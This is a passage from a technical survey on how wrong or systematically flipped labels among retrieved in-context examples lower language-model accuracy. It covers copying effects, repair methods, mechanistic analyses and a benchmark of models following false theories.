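The probability *p* depends on whether the neighbour has the same correct answer as the query and whether its label is correct. If 90% of neighbours share the query's answer and a random 20% of labels in a two-way task are flipped, *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.74 and the vote's accuracy falls from 0.991 to 0.886. If the examples are instead chosen at random and the two answers are equally common, each label has a 50% chance of matching the query's answer with or without the flips, so the vote stays at chance. Label noise therefore lowers the vote's accuracy only when the examples carry information about the query, and retrievers are meant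 to select such examples.

The second calculation uses linear attention with equal fixed weights, which multiplies each label by its input's similarity to the query and averages the results. With inputs scaled to length 1, changing the label of input $x_i$ by Δ moves the prediction for query $x_q$ by $\cos(x_q, x_i)\,\Delta / n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. With five examples, the prediction moves by 0.18Δ if the cosine is 0.9 and by 0.02Δ if it is 0.1. A typing error that turns a five-star rating into one star (Δ = −4) would therefore lower the predicted rating by 0.72 stars in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

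In a predictor whose weights add up to 1, such as kernel regression, an example's weight depends instead on how close it is to the query relative to the other examples. If all five examples have a cosine of 0.9, each gets a weight of 0.2, the same as if they all had 0.1. If one has 0.9 and the other four have 0.1, the close one gets 0.69 of the weight, so its label largely determines the answer. Both versions predict that a wrong label matters most when its example is much closer to the query than the others.

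### The dispute over random labels

The best-known experiment on this subject seemed to show that labels hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples drawn at random from the training data, with every label replaced by one picked at random from the possible answers. They tested six models, with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used both the direct method, which picks the label that is most probable given the input, and the channel method, which picks the label that makes the input's text most probable.

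Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points for nearly all combinations of model and method. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In a test on nine datasets, Min and colleagues made every label wrong. Three of the four combinations they tested kept at least 92% of the gain over a prompt with no examples, while GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification.

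Other changes to the examples usually did more harm than wrong labels. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered the direct method's scores by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model what inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out.

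Three features of the experiment made a small effect likely. In a task with two possible answers, a random label is right half of the time. Several of the models using the direct method were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so they had little accuracy to lose. The examples were also chosen at random, so by the vote calculation their labels carried little information about the query.

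Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averaging over datasets hid large effects. They varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{percentage of correct labels}$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the model's sensitivity to wrong labels. In their own set-up, which measured classification by accuracy instead of the score Min and colleagues used, the average slope was as high as 0.309. At that slope, randomly labelling the demonstrations in a two-way task would lower accuracy by about 15 points. On a hate speech dataset the slope reached 0.815, and GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. On a few datasets the slope was slightly negative.

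They also measured how much of the benefit of examples comes from the labels being right:

$$\text{label effect} = \frac{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{accuracy with random labels}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}$$

If a model scores 60% with no examples, 80% with correctly labelled ones and 75% with randomly labelled ones, correct labels account for 5 of the 20 points gained from examples, a ratio of 0.25.

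The channel method, a more detailed task description and a correction for the model's general preference for some label words each lowered sensitivity to the labels, while more examples raised it. Sensitivity generally rose with model size up to about 6 billion weights and then levelled off, although Yoo and colleagues had suspected that larger models would rely more on prior knowledge and less on the labels. Tasks with a slope below 0.1 were mostly ones on which the model did little better than guessing even with correct labels.

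The hate-speech result is partly due to an uneven mix of labels. When one label is much more common than the other, flipping labels also changes which one dominates the prompt, and models tend to favour the dominant label. With balanced examples on datasets of this kind, the average slope was still 0.189 for the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

The two results are compatible because, with random examples, the average loss from wrong labels can be small even when the loss on some tasks is very large. A practitioner cannot tell from the average which kind of task they have. Neither study used retrieved examples.

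### Copying the label of a near-identical input

Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) ran that missing comparison in *Z-ICL*. They gave GPT-J either random examples or the nearest neighbours of each query, with correct or random labels, on three sets of product and business reviews. Random labels did about as well as correct ones when the examples were random, but significantly worse when they were nearest neighbours.

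When a retrieved example closely resembles the query, the model tends to repeat that example's label whether or not it is right, which researchers have called the copying effect. In one case, the query was a lukewarm comment about a music player that was "not worth the price", and the retrieved examples included a similar complaint about a player not being worth any price. Changing the label on that complaint switched GPT-J's answer from "great" to "terrible".

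To measure the effect, they put an exact copy of the query among the examples, with either the right label or the wrong one.

| Label on the copy | GPT-J repeated it | GPT-NeoX repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The first row is weak evidence of copying because the models would often have been right anyway, but the second row is strong evidence. The task has two possible answers, so GPT-J was right on only 26.1% of the queries whose copy had the wrong label, compared with 84.4% when it saw random examples with correct labels.

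Part of the mechanism is a set of attention heads that attend to an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what followed it. When Lyu and colleagues switched off the heads most responsible for copying, accuracy improved for every method of choosing examples, and most of all for nearest neighbours.

They wanted to build examples without labelled data by pairing retrieved sentences with random labels, so copying was a serious problem for them. They used two remedies. The first replaced each retrieved sentence with the one next to it in the source text, which is on the same subject but less similar to the query. The second wrote the labels as synonyms, such as "good" and "bad" when the possible answers were "great" and "terrible". On six datasets, GPT-J with the channel method averaged 61.0% with no examples, 58.5% with nearest neighbours and random labels, and 65.8% with both remedies.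 Random examples with correct labels gave 67.9%. Both remedies weaken the link between example and answer, so with a mostly correct pool they would also discard useful evidence.

A simple formula that includes the prior can fit both the random-label result and the copying effect. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, a 2026 study discussed further below, adds the model's prior for each answer to a similarity-weighted count of the examples that carry it. Stripped down, the score of an answer $y$ is

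$$\log P_0(y) + \beta \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} s(x_q, x_i)$$

where $P_0$ is the probability the model gives with no examples and $\beta$ is the weight of the evidence. Suppose the right answer is "positive", the model alone gives it a probability of 73%, and $\beta$ is 2. Of five examples, two say "positive" and three, wrongly, say "negative". If every example has a similarity of 0.1 to the query, the probability of "positive" slips to 69% and the answer stays right. If every example has a similarity of 0.9, it falls to 31% and the answer is wrong. The labels are the same in both prompts, but in the second they outweigh the prior.

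*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) tested small models trained on synthetic two-way classification tasks. With 20% of the labels in the context flipped, the models reproduced the flipped labels for the examples themselves but classified every new input correctly. They still generalised well with 40% flipped. This is probably because random high-dimensional inputs are seldom close to one another, so no single wrong label has much influence on a new query. A retriever selects examples close to the query, so their wrong labels can have more influence.

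### Wrong answers in generated text

Copying can do more damage when the model writes an answer than when it chooses from a short list. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, illustrate this with a question about the smallest unit of living things. The prompt contains one similar question, about the smallest unit of an organ. Llama-2-7B answers "Cells" when the stored answer is "Cells" and "Earth" when the stored answer is "Earth".

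They corrupted 20%, 40% or 60% of the pool's answers for six tasks: two sets of factual questions, two reading tests, and two tasks that turn English into database queries or shell commands. For irrelevant noise, they replaced an answer with one from a different task. For relevant noise, they replaced it with a wrong but related answer written by GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of Llama-2-7B's answers that exactly match the reference, averaged over the six tasks. The last column shows the scores with a repair added, which the next part explains.

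| Answers in the pool | Random examples | Most similar examples | Most similar, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 35.9 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| 20% irrelevant | 30.6 | 33.8 | 40.1 |
| 40% irrelevant | 22.4 | 25.1 | 34.7 |
| 60% irrelevant | 14.4 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 20% relevant | 33.7 | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| 40% relevant | 31.2 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| 60% relevant | 27.3 | 30.1 | 34.2 |

Retrieving similar examples beat choosing random ones by 6.7 points with a clean pool, but by only 1.0 point when 60% of the answers were irrelevant. For database queries, retrieval did worse than random selection at that noise level. Similar examples fell from 44.2 with a clean pool to 10.0, while random ones fell from 28.0 to 14.1. A larger model, Llama-2-13B, was no more robust, and its average score fell from 45.1 to 18.9 over the same range.

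Adding examples didn't help either. With noisy pools, eight generally did worse than two, although under the vote calculation extra examples help as long as most of them are right. Voting is probably the wrong model for this kind of task. Several reviews can share the label "positive", but stored answers to different questions are different strings, so the correct ones cannot outvote a wrong one. A longer list mainly raises the chance of including a mistake, which at 20% noise is 36% with two examples and 83% with eight.

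Gao and colleagues contrast their result with the apparent tolerance of noise in classification, but their follow-up suggests that retrieval also helps explain the difference. They tested GPT-Neo on SST-2 and on AGNews, a set of news stories to sort by topic. Noise barely affected accuracy when the examples were random but reduced it significantly when they were the most similar ones, as the calculations predict.

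### Newer measurements

Few studies appear to have measured the effect of label noise among retrieved examples on models from 2025 and 2026. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) notes that earlier retrieval studies generally kept the original labels. Its experiments reassign the labels of retrieved examples and compare the model's predictions with a direct vote of the same neighbours, but they concern conflicting instructions more than accidental labelling errors. *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* flipped two or four of 16 labels at random on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 8B with ordinary prompts lost more accuracy than the paper's alternative, which turns the examples into adjustments to the model's weights.

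The most direct recent evidence comes from *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), which gave wrong labels to 10%, 30% or 50% of a pool of examples. The wrong labels were drawn with equal probability from all the wrong classes, or only from the three classes nearest the true one. At 30%, the first kind of noise lowered performance by 3.9 points and the second by 7.0. With the second kind, prompts with examples scored only 0.7 points higher than a prompt with none (confidence interval −1.5 to 2.9). Clean examples must therefore have improved performance by about 7.7 points, and the noise removed roughly nine-tenths of that gain.

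This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that related wrong answers did less harm than unrelated ones, probably because the tasks differ. In a classification task with 77 categories, such as BANKING77, a 30% error rate spread evenly over the 76 wrong categories gives each about 0.4% of the labels, so no single wrong label appears often. If the errors fall on three similar categories, each gets about 10%. When the model has to write an answer, it isn't choosing among labels by how often they appear. A related wrong answer still shows it what kind of text to produce and where to look for it, while an irrelevant one encourages it to ignore the question.

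Checking labels by hand recovered little accuracy. Auditing a random 10% of the noisy pool recovered 0.7 of the 7.0 points lost, as expected if checking a tenth of the pool finds about a tenth of the mistakes. Auditing the 10% of examples that the retriever returned most often recovered 1.0 point, which was not distinguishable from the random audit's gain. A team that cannot check most of its pool needs a way to find the labels most likely to be wrong.

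### Swapping suspect examples for their neighbours

The repair in the table above, Local Perplexity Ranking, uses the model itself to find them. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $z_1, \dots, z_T$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For example, a text of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4. Gao and colleagues found that, as expected, a question followed by a wrong answer has a higher perplexity on average than the same question followed by the right one, but the difference was too small to tell whether an individual example was correct. Perplexity also depends on how unusual the question is, so a correct answer to an obscure mathematics question can have a higher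 perplexity than a wrong answer about daily life.

Perplexity can be a weak signal of a wrong label. If a review and its one-token label total 50 tokens, making the label 100 times less probable raises the perplexity of the whole by only about 10%. The perplexities of two ordinary reviews can easily differ by more than that.

The method therefore compares each example only with its closest neighbours, assuming that similar questions are about equally surprising.

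1. The usual retriever chooses the examples for the query.
2. For each chosen example, software finds the four stored examples most similar to it.
3. The model computes the perplexity of all five, and the software ranks them from lowest to highest.
4. If the chosen example's position divided by five is at least 0.5, the software replaces it with its nearest neighbour whose ratio is below 0.5.

Only the two examples with the lowest perplexity in each group of five pass. Suppose the retriever returns review A from the film website, which an employee has wrongly marked "negative". If A has a perplexity of 45 and its neighbours have 34, 37, 40 and 43, A ranks last, and the nearer of the neighbours with 34 and 37 replaces it.

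The rule also replaces many correct examples, because some of the five must rank third or lower even if all their labels are right. With a clean pool, the average score fell only slightly, from 42.6 to 42.2, because the replacements were nearly as relevant. On shell commands, where the closest example is often a useful template, the score fell from 35.7 to 33.9.

The gains were large when the pool was noisy. On SciQ, a set of science questions with supporting passages, the score with similar examples rose from 29.31 to 48.06 at 60% irrelevant noise. The average gain over four tasks fell from 10.0 points at 60% irrelevant noise to 0.9 at 90%, when a suspect example often has no correct neighbour. Weaker models also gained less. At 60% irrelevant noise, the gain was 5.2 points with OPT-6.7B and 0.5 with the smaller OPT-1.3B.

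Choosing the least surprising of 100 candidates took about five times as long as the local method. It scored 2.2 points lower on clean pools but 2.3 points higher at 60% irrelevant noise. The local method compares each example with its neighbours, which is no longer an advantage once most of the neighbours are wrong.

### Deleting them from the pool

Liang, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, tried to give each stored example a score that does not depend on whether its neighbours are correct. They start from the model's surprise at the answer alone, given the question. Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the average over the answer's tokens of the negative log-probability, and $L(y)$ the same quantity when the model sees no question. Dividing one by the other corrects for answers that are common or rare in themselves:

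$$r(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

The ratio is still not comparable between subjects, because a model knows more about some than others. For Gemma-2B, correct answers that were dates looked about as suspicious as some wrong answers that were sports teams. The second correction therefore pairs the same question with 50 other answers $y'_j$ and averages their ratios:

$$\text{cleanliness}(x, y) = \frac{\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} r(x, y'_j)}{r(x, y)}$$

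A high score means that the stored answer fits its question much better than arbitrary answers do. For the question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", suppose $L(y)$ is 8 for both "Mercury" and "Venus", while $L(y \mid x)$ is 0.4 for "Mercury" and 3.2 for "Venus". The ratios $L(y \mid x)/L(y)$ are then 0.05 and 0.4. If the ratio for arbitrary answers averages 1.0, "Mercury" scores 20 and "Venus" scores 2.5.

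The software then fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores of the whole pool, treats the lower curve as the wrong answers, and deletes every example that is more likely to belong to that curve than to the higher one. Retrieval then runs as usual on the remaining examples. The next table gives results for Llama-2-7B on SciQ and WebQuestions when the most similar examples are retrieved.

| Answers in the pool | SciQ, no repair | SciQ, local ranking | SciQ, dual debiasing | WebQuestions, no repair | WebQuestions, local ranking | WebQuestions, dual debiasing |
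|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 74.14 | 69.20 | 74.66 | 44.11 | 26.49 | 36.33 |
| 60% irrelevant | 36.95 | 41.21 | 74.89 | 15.77 | 14.37 | 34.13 |
| 80% irrelevant | 18.56 | 22.82 | 75.34 | 7.09 | 6.35 | 29.29 |
| 80% relevant | 48.22 | 40.11 | 74.71 | 14.48 | 9.59 | 26.30 |

On SciQ the deletion undid almost all the damage, even when four answers in five were wrong. The supporting passages probably helped, because a passage that contains the right answer makes a wrong answer easy to spot. A smaller scoring model, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights, gave nearly the same results, so the scoring need not take much compute.

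On WebQuestions, cleaning a pool that had no errors lowered the score by 7.8 points, so some of the deleted examples must have been correct and useful. Many of this dataset's test questions have duplicates in the pool, so deleting even a modest number of correct examples could remove answers that the model would otherwise have copied. The main results also use the better of two versions of the method for each setting, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

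Liang and colleagues found that Local Perplexity Ranking often did worse than no repair. With a clean pool, it lowered their WebQuestions score by 17.6 points, whereas Gao and colleagues had measured a loss of 0.9 points on the same dataset with the same kind of retrieval. Both teams used versions of Llama-2-7B. Such a large gap suggests that their implementations or prompts differed, so it is still unclear how the two methods compare.

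The scores miss some long wrong answers. On WebQuestions with 40% relevant noise, 36% of the wrong answers that slipped through were longer than seven tokens, compared with 12% of those the method caught. Liang and colleagues warn that it could also delete correct examples that look odd to the model. This is a serious limitation when the pool is meant to supply information missing from the model's training. If a company's product has an unusual name, the right answers in its help-desk pool will look odd to the model. If one rater's opinions differ from the majority's, a filter based on the model's expectations will tend to remove the labels that make that rater's pool useful.

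Two selection methods from late 2025 address a related problem, in which similar examples have conflicting labels. Chen, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning*, treat a prediction as labels spreading from examples to the query, and argue that the error is smaller when the examples' labels agree. They generate synthetic examples to obtain neighbours with consistent labels, and report better results than plain similarity on several benchmarks. *Learn to Select* (2025) retrieves examples by similarity, then prefers those whose label distribution is close to the query's. Because the query's true label is unknown, its distribution must be estimated, and the accuracy of that estimate limits the method. Examples whose labels agree may also all be mislabelled.

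### One edit and its limits

A more recent approach corrects the prompt and leaves the pool unchanged. In *You Only Edit Once*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with the examples most similar to the query and let a small model keep the set, delete one example, or replace one with another candidate. The model receives the query, the chosen examples with their labels, and the rest of the 16 nearest candidates. Its instructions are to avoid examples that superficially resemble the query but have a misleading label.

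The editor, which has 1.7 billion weights, learned by trial and error. For each training query it proposed eight edits, and each edit earned a reward of 1 if Llama-3-8B then answered correctly and 0 if it did not. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by the kind of answer they require, Llama-3-8B scored 52.8% with the single most similar example, 31.2% after edits by the untrained editor and 65.6% after edits by the trained one.

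Across three classification datasets and four models, the average with one example rose from 81.2% to 88.1%, and the editor did better than similarity in 46 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and prompt size. It added 11% to the running time in a one-example test on TREC. The gains were smaller with eight or 16 examples, and the editor did not consistently help on mathematics problems. On TREC with four examples, choosing the best possible edit with knowledge of the right answer would have added 16.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 26.0 for Llama-3-8B. The editor added 7.4 and 8.2 points.

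None of these tests used a deliberately mislabelled pool, so it is unknown how well the editor recognises a wrong label. The paper's theory does bear on the question. Wen and colleagues consider a majority vote of an odd number of examples, in which each retrieved example is right with probability at least $\alpha$ (above one half), whatever is true of the others. Among the failed votes that replacements from the candidates could repair, the share that needs more than $h$ replacements is at most

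$$\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{h}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, at most 25% of these failures need more than one replacement, and a sharper version of the bound lowers this to 12.5% for five examples. The earlier vote calculation is consistent with both bounds. When five independent labels are each right with probability 0.8, the vote fails 5.8% of the time. In 88% of those failures, exactly three labels are wrong, so correcting one of them is enough.

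The condition "whatever is true of the others" matters most. Wen and colleagues give an example of five labels that are all right with probability 0.99 and all wrong otherwise. Each label is 99% reliable, yet the vote fails once in 100 times, instead of about once in 100,000 if the labels were independent, and correcting each failure requires replacing three labels. Weaker dependence also makes the vote less accurate. If five labels that are each right 80% of the time are all right or all wrong together in half of all prompts and independent in the other half, the vote is right 87.1% of the time, compared with 94.2% if they were always independent.

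Retrieval makes such joint errors more likely, because it collects examples that resemble one another. Suppose 20% of the film website's labels are wrong, but almost all the mistakes are on sarcastic reviews, which an employee took literally. Most queries would retrieve five correctly labelled reviews, but a sarcastic query could retrieve five sarcastic reviews with the same mistake, and a vote among them would be unanimous and wrong. Local Perplexity Ranking would then replace a mislabelled review with a neighbour that is probably mislabelled too, and a single edit would leave four wrong labels in the prompt.

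## Demonstrations that consistently teach a false rule

Correct labels in a prompt can often outweigh scattered mistakes, but if every label is wrong in the same way, there are no correct labels to do so. If the employee who labelled the film website's reviews misread the form and entered every label backwards, a model could learn the reversed rule from those reviews and mislabel a new review by applying it.

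Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe a model in this position as weighing two rules:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{false rule} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{true rule} \mid \text{examples})} = \log\frac{P(\text{false rule})}{P(\text{true rule})} + \text{evidence from the examples}$$

Suppose a model assigns the reversed rule a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and assigns each label a 90% probability of following whichever rule holds. Each reversed label then multiplies the odds of the reversed rule by 9, and each ordinary label divides them by 9. The probability of the reversed rule rises to 7.5% after two reversed examples, 42% after three, 87% after four and 98% after five. If only two labels in ten are wrong, the eight correct ones outweigh them, and the reversed rule ends up less likely than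 at the start. Adding examples therefore protects against scattered errors but strengthens a consistent false rule.

In the fitted formula, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sentences of financial news whose three sentiment labels had swapped meanings. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out data, though part of that data came from altering the model's internal activations as well as its prompt. The model needed many more examples to adopt the swapped labels than to imitate a personality.

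### Flipped labels and the size of the model

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports an influential test of whether models follow a false rule taught by their demonstrations. The researchers used six binary classification tasks, put 16 examples of each class in the prompt and flipped a growing share of the labels, but scored predictions against the original labels. When all the labels are flipped, a model that ignores them keeps its accuracy, and one that follows them falls below 50%. A model that is normally 90% accurate and follows the flipped labels perfectly falls to 10%.

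The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when every label was flipped. Small models' predictions barely changed. The original GPT-3 models fell to about chance but not below it. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the versions further trained to follow instructions never fell below chance. Larger models presumably encode the meaning of "positive" more firmly, so it was not obvious in advance that examples would sway them more. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test on other model families, with 16 examples, and larger models were again easier to sway.

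Flipped labels do affect small models, however. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4% on the film sentences of SST-2, compared with 92.5% with correctly labelled ones, so about half of its answers followed the false rule. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples cannot make models of this size adopt a reversed meaning. But the test stopped at eight examples, and a model partway through the switch that Bigelow and colleagues describe would produce the same figures.

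Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested open LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on examples with flipped labels, using every number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. They counted the flipped label as the right answer. Accuracy rose significantly above guessing, and they say their results do not support the claim that small models ignore flipped labels.

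However, the models remained less sure of flipped labels than of ordinary ones. Kossen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when a model is certain and highest when it considers all answers equally likely. On SST-2, with the longest prompts, entropy was 0.52 higher for flipped labels than for ordinary ones in LLaMA-2-7B and 0.17 higher in LLaMA-2-70B. The gap levelled off as examples were added, so more examples would probably not have closed it. Telling the models about the flip helped only at first. The models learned the meaningless labels "A" and "B" faster than flipped labels but more slowly than ordinary ones.

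Kossen and colleagues also changed the rule partway through the prompt. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, the models leaned towards the rule used in the examples nearest the query. If a pool mixes two labelling conventions, the order of the retrieved examples can therefore affect which convention the model adopts.

### How the false answer emerges inside a model

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the point in a model's computation where the false rule takes over. They used 14 text-classification datasets and up to 40 examples per prompt, and gave every example of a class the label of one particular other class. At 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct labels. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels were correct. The larger drop with the false rule does not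 isolate the effect of consistency, because those prompts also contained more wrong labels. On the nine tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the wrong label that the false rule predicted about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start, which is better evidence that it was learning the rule and not just getting confused.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a prediction. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that applies the same conversion to every layer's output, to find what the model would have answered if it had stopped at each one. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false examples. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with false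 ones.

They then switched off parts of GPT-J after layer 16. The table shows its average accuracy in per cent.

| Version of GPT-J | False rule | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| Late layers off | 47.7 | 64.0 |
| Only the attention heads in late layers off | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| Only the other parts of late layers off | 38.0 | 65.8 |

The late attention heads account for nearly all of the improvement. But the middle layers hold the right answer only partially, since accuracy with the late layers off was still 16 points lower with false examples than with correct ones. The same change helped other models much less, improving GPT2-XL by 2.7 points and GPT-NeoX by 0.9.

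Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to heads that look back at the labels of earlier examples from the query's class and raise the probability of those labels. The copying heads that Lyu and colleagues found work in a similar way. Halawi and colleagues identified their heads with a toy task that put objects in the wrong category, such as "beet" under "sport". Switching off the five strongest heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average and had little effect when the labels were correct. Switching off five random heads barely helped. Most of the gap remained, so other parts of the model must contribute, although setting a head's output to zero can also disrupt a model in unrelated ways.

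A related failure can appear in a model's written reasoning. In a case study from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's stored memory wrongly linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. The agent's reasoning identified 61 as the correct answer to a problem, but the agent still doubled it and gave 122.

### FakeContext-Bench

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested whether models adopt false rules about the world, whereas flipped labels only reverse the names of categories. Their FakeContext-Bench has 3,500 questions, based on five variations of each of 700 false theories in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, statistics, history and computer science. The researchers took 200 of the theories from pseudoscience on the internet and invented the other 500 in the same style.

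In one physics question, the user describes a personal theory in which every moving object has a "motion force", equal to its mass times its final velocity divided by the time. Three worked examples follow it:

| Mass | Change in velocity | Time | Answer in the prompt | Correct force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 10 to 15 m/s | 5 s | 6 | 2 |
| 3 kg | 4 to 12 m/s | 6 s | 6 | 4 |
| 5 kg | 7 to 14 m/s | 2 s | 35 | 17.5 |

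The question then asks for the "actual average net force" on a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The false theory gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons. The correct calculation uses the change in velocity, 6 m/s, and gives 4 × 6 / 3 = 8 newtons. A model that answers 24 has worked out the false theory correctly but applied it to a real object, for which it does not hold.

Every question has one registered answer that is true and a different one that follows from the false rule. The main score is the Reality Rate:

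$$\text{Reality Rate} = \frac{N_R}{N_R + N_C}$$

where $N_R$ is the number of true answers and $N_C$ the number that follow the false rule. Leaving out all other answers keeps ordinary mistakes from counting as obedience to the prompt. The next table gives the results for six leading models in per cent.

| Model | True answer | False-rule answer | Other | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57 | 40.43 | 10.00 | 55.08 |
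| Kimi K3 | 40.31 | 49.71 | 9.97 | 44.78 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17 | 53.23 | 7.60 | 42.39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.37 | 54.51 | 8.11 | 40.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40 | 56.54 | 10.06 | 37.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86 | 81.94 | 5.20 | 13.56 |

Five of the six models gave the false-rule answer more often than the true one. The test dates from September 2026 and did not include newer models.

The actual rates of true answers may be slightly higher than these. A program scores the replies, and when a reply mentions both answers, it must determine which one the model settled on. Li and colleagues had people check 100 such replies. The program agreed with them on all 43 replies they judged to follow the false rule, but on only 47 of the 54 they judged to give the true answer.

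Greater size did not protect Qwen3 models from false rules either. Accuracy on ICLEval, a general test of in-context learning, rose from 44.85% for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 72.25% for the one with 14 billion, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12%. Li and colleagues describe this as a decline with scale, but the rate was 27.66% at 4 billion weights and 27.51% at 8 billion, so almost all of the drop comes from the largest model. It is safer to conclude that the larger models were much better at in-context learning but no better at judging when to use it.

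The worked examples caused most of the drop in the Qwen3 models' Reality Rate. Removing them from the prompts raised the rate by 29.83 points on average, compared with 7.53 points for removing only the statement of the theory. Removing both raised it by 43.82 points, from about 27% to roughly 70%. The remaining errors therefore don't come from the prompt, probably because small models get the facts wrong, and some of the false theories imitate common errors.

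Li and colleagues also looked for neurons that carry the false rule in Qwen3-4B. Using prompts with and without the examples for 486 theories, they searched layers 24 to 35, the last third of the network, for neurons that became more active when the examples were present and pushed the output towards the false answer. On 209 other theories, they then kept the examples in the prompt but reset those neurons to their activity without the examples. Resetting 5, 20 and 50 neurons raised the score of the true answer relative to the false one by 0.024, 0.047 and 0.069. Resetting random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

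These shifts are very small. The largest multiplies the odds of the true answer by 1.07, which would raise a 25% chance to about 26%. The search also left out the first 24 layers, where the output is harder to interpret. Adding examples changes a prompt's length and format as well as its content. The results fit the evidence from GPT-J that late layers favour the false answer, but the shifts explain little of the models' behaviour.

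### When the unusual rule is the one the user wants

A model is often right to follow a strange rule in its demonstrations. For example, a clinic may label a message "positive" when it reports that a test found a disease, even though the news is bad. A model that used the everyday meaning of "positive" would mislabel these messages, so the demonstrations show it the clinic's meaning.

Researchers disagree about how to score answers that follow flipped labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* counts them as wrong, and Kossen and colleagues count them as right. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained models to follow examples in the prompt more closely. Symbol tuning replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary ones such as "Foo" and "Bar" and removes the instructions, so that a model can learn the task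 only from the examples. It raised accuracy on flipped labels by between 26.5 and 34.0 points in three sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM. Average accuracy was still not significantly better than guessing, because the models had started far below that level. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also found that examples in the prompt were a poor way to teach flipped labels, and that models did much better after further training on prompts with examples.

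Whether the model should follow the examples depends on what the user wants, so the prompt has to indicate that. FakeContext-Bench does this only through ordinary wording, by presenting the theory as a personal theory or an unsupported revision and making the question about what is actually true. Its prompts include no statement that the theory is false and no instruction to ignore it.

This wording is not always clear. In the physics example, the user also writes that the theory applies to actual physical objects and defines "motion force" as the actual average net force, which a reader could take as a request to use the user's formula. The most helpful reply might give both numbers and explain the difference, but the scorer credits only the one the reply settles on. Some of the false-rule answers in the table may therefore rest on defensible readings of the question, although this seems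 unlikely to explain a rate as low as 13.56%.

Retrieved prompts usually give a model even less information, because they contain only inputs and answers. A pool that an employee labelled backwards by mistake looks exactly like one from a website that reverses the labels on purpose. Unless the instruction describes the website's convention, the model can only use its prior to judge which case it is in.

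### Training on rules that do and do not apply

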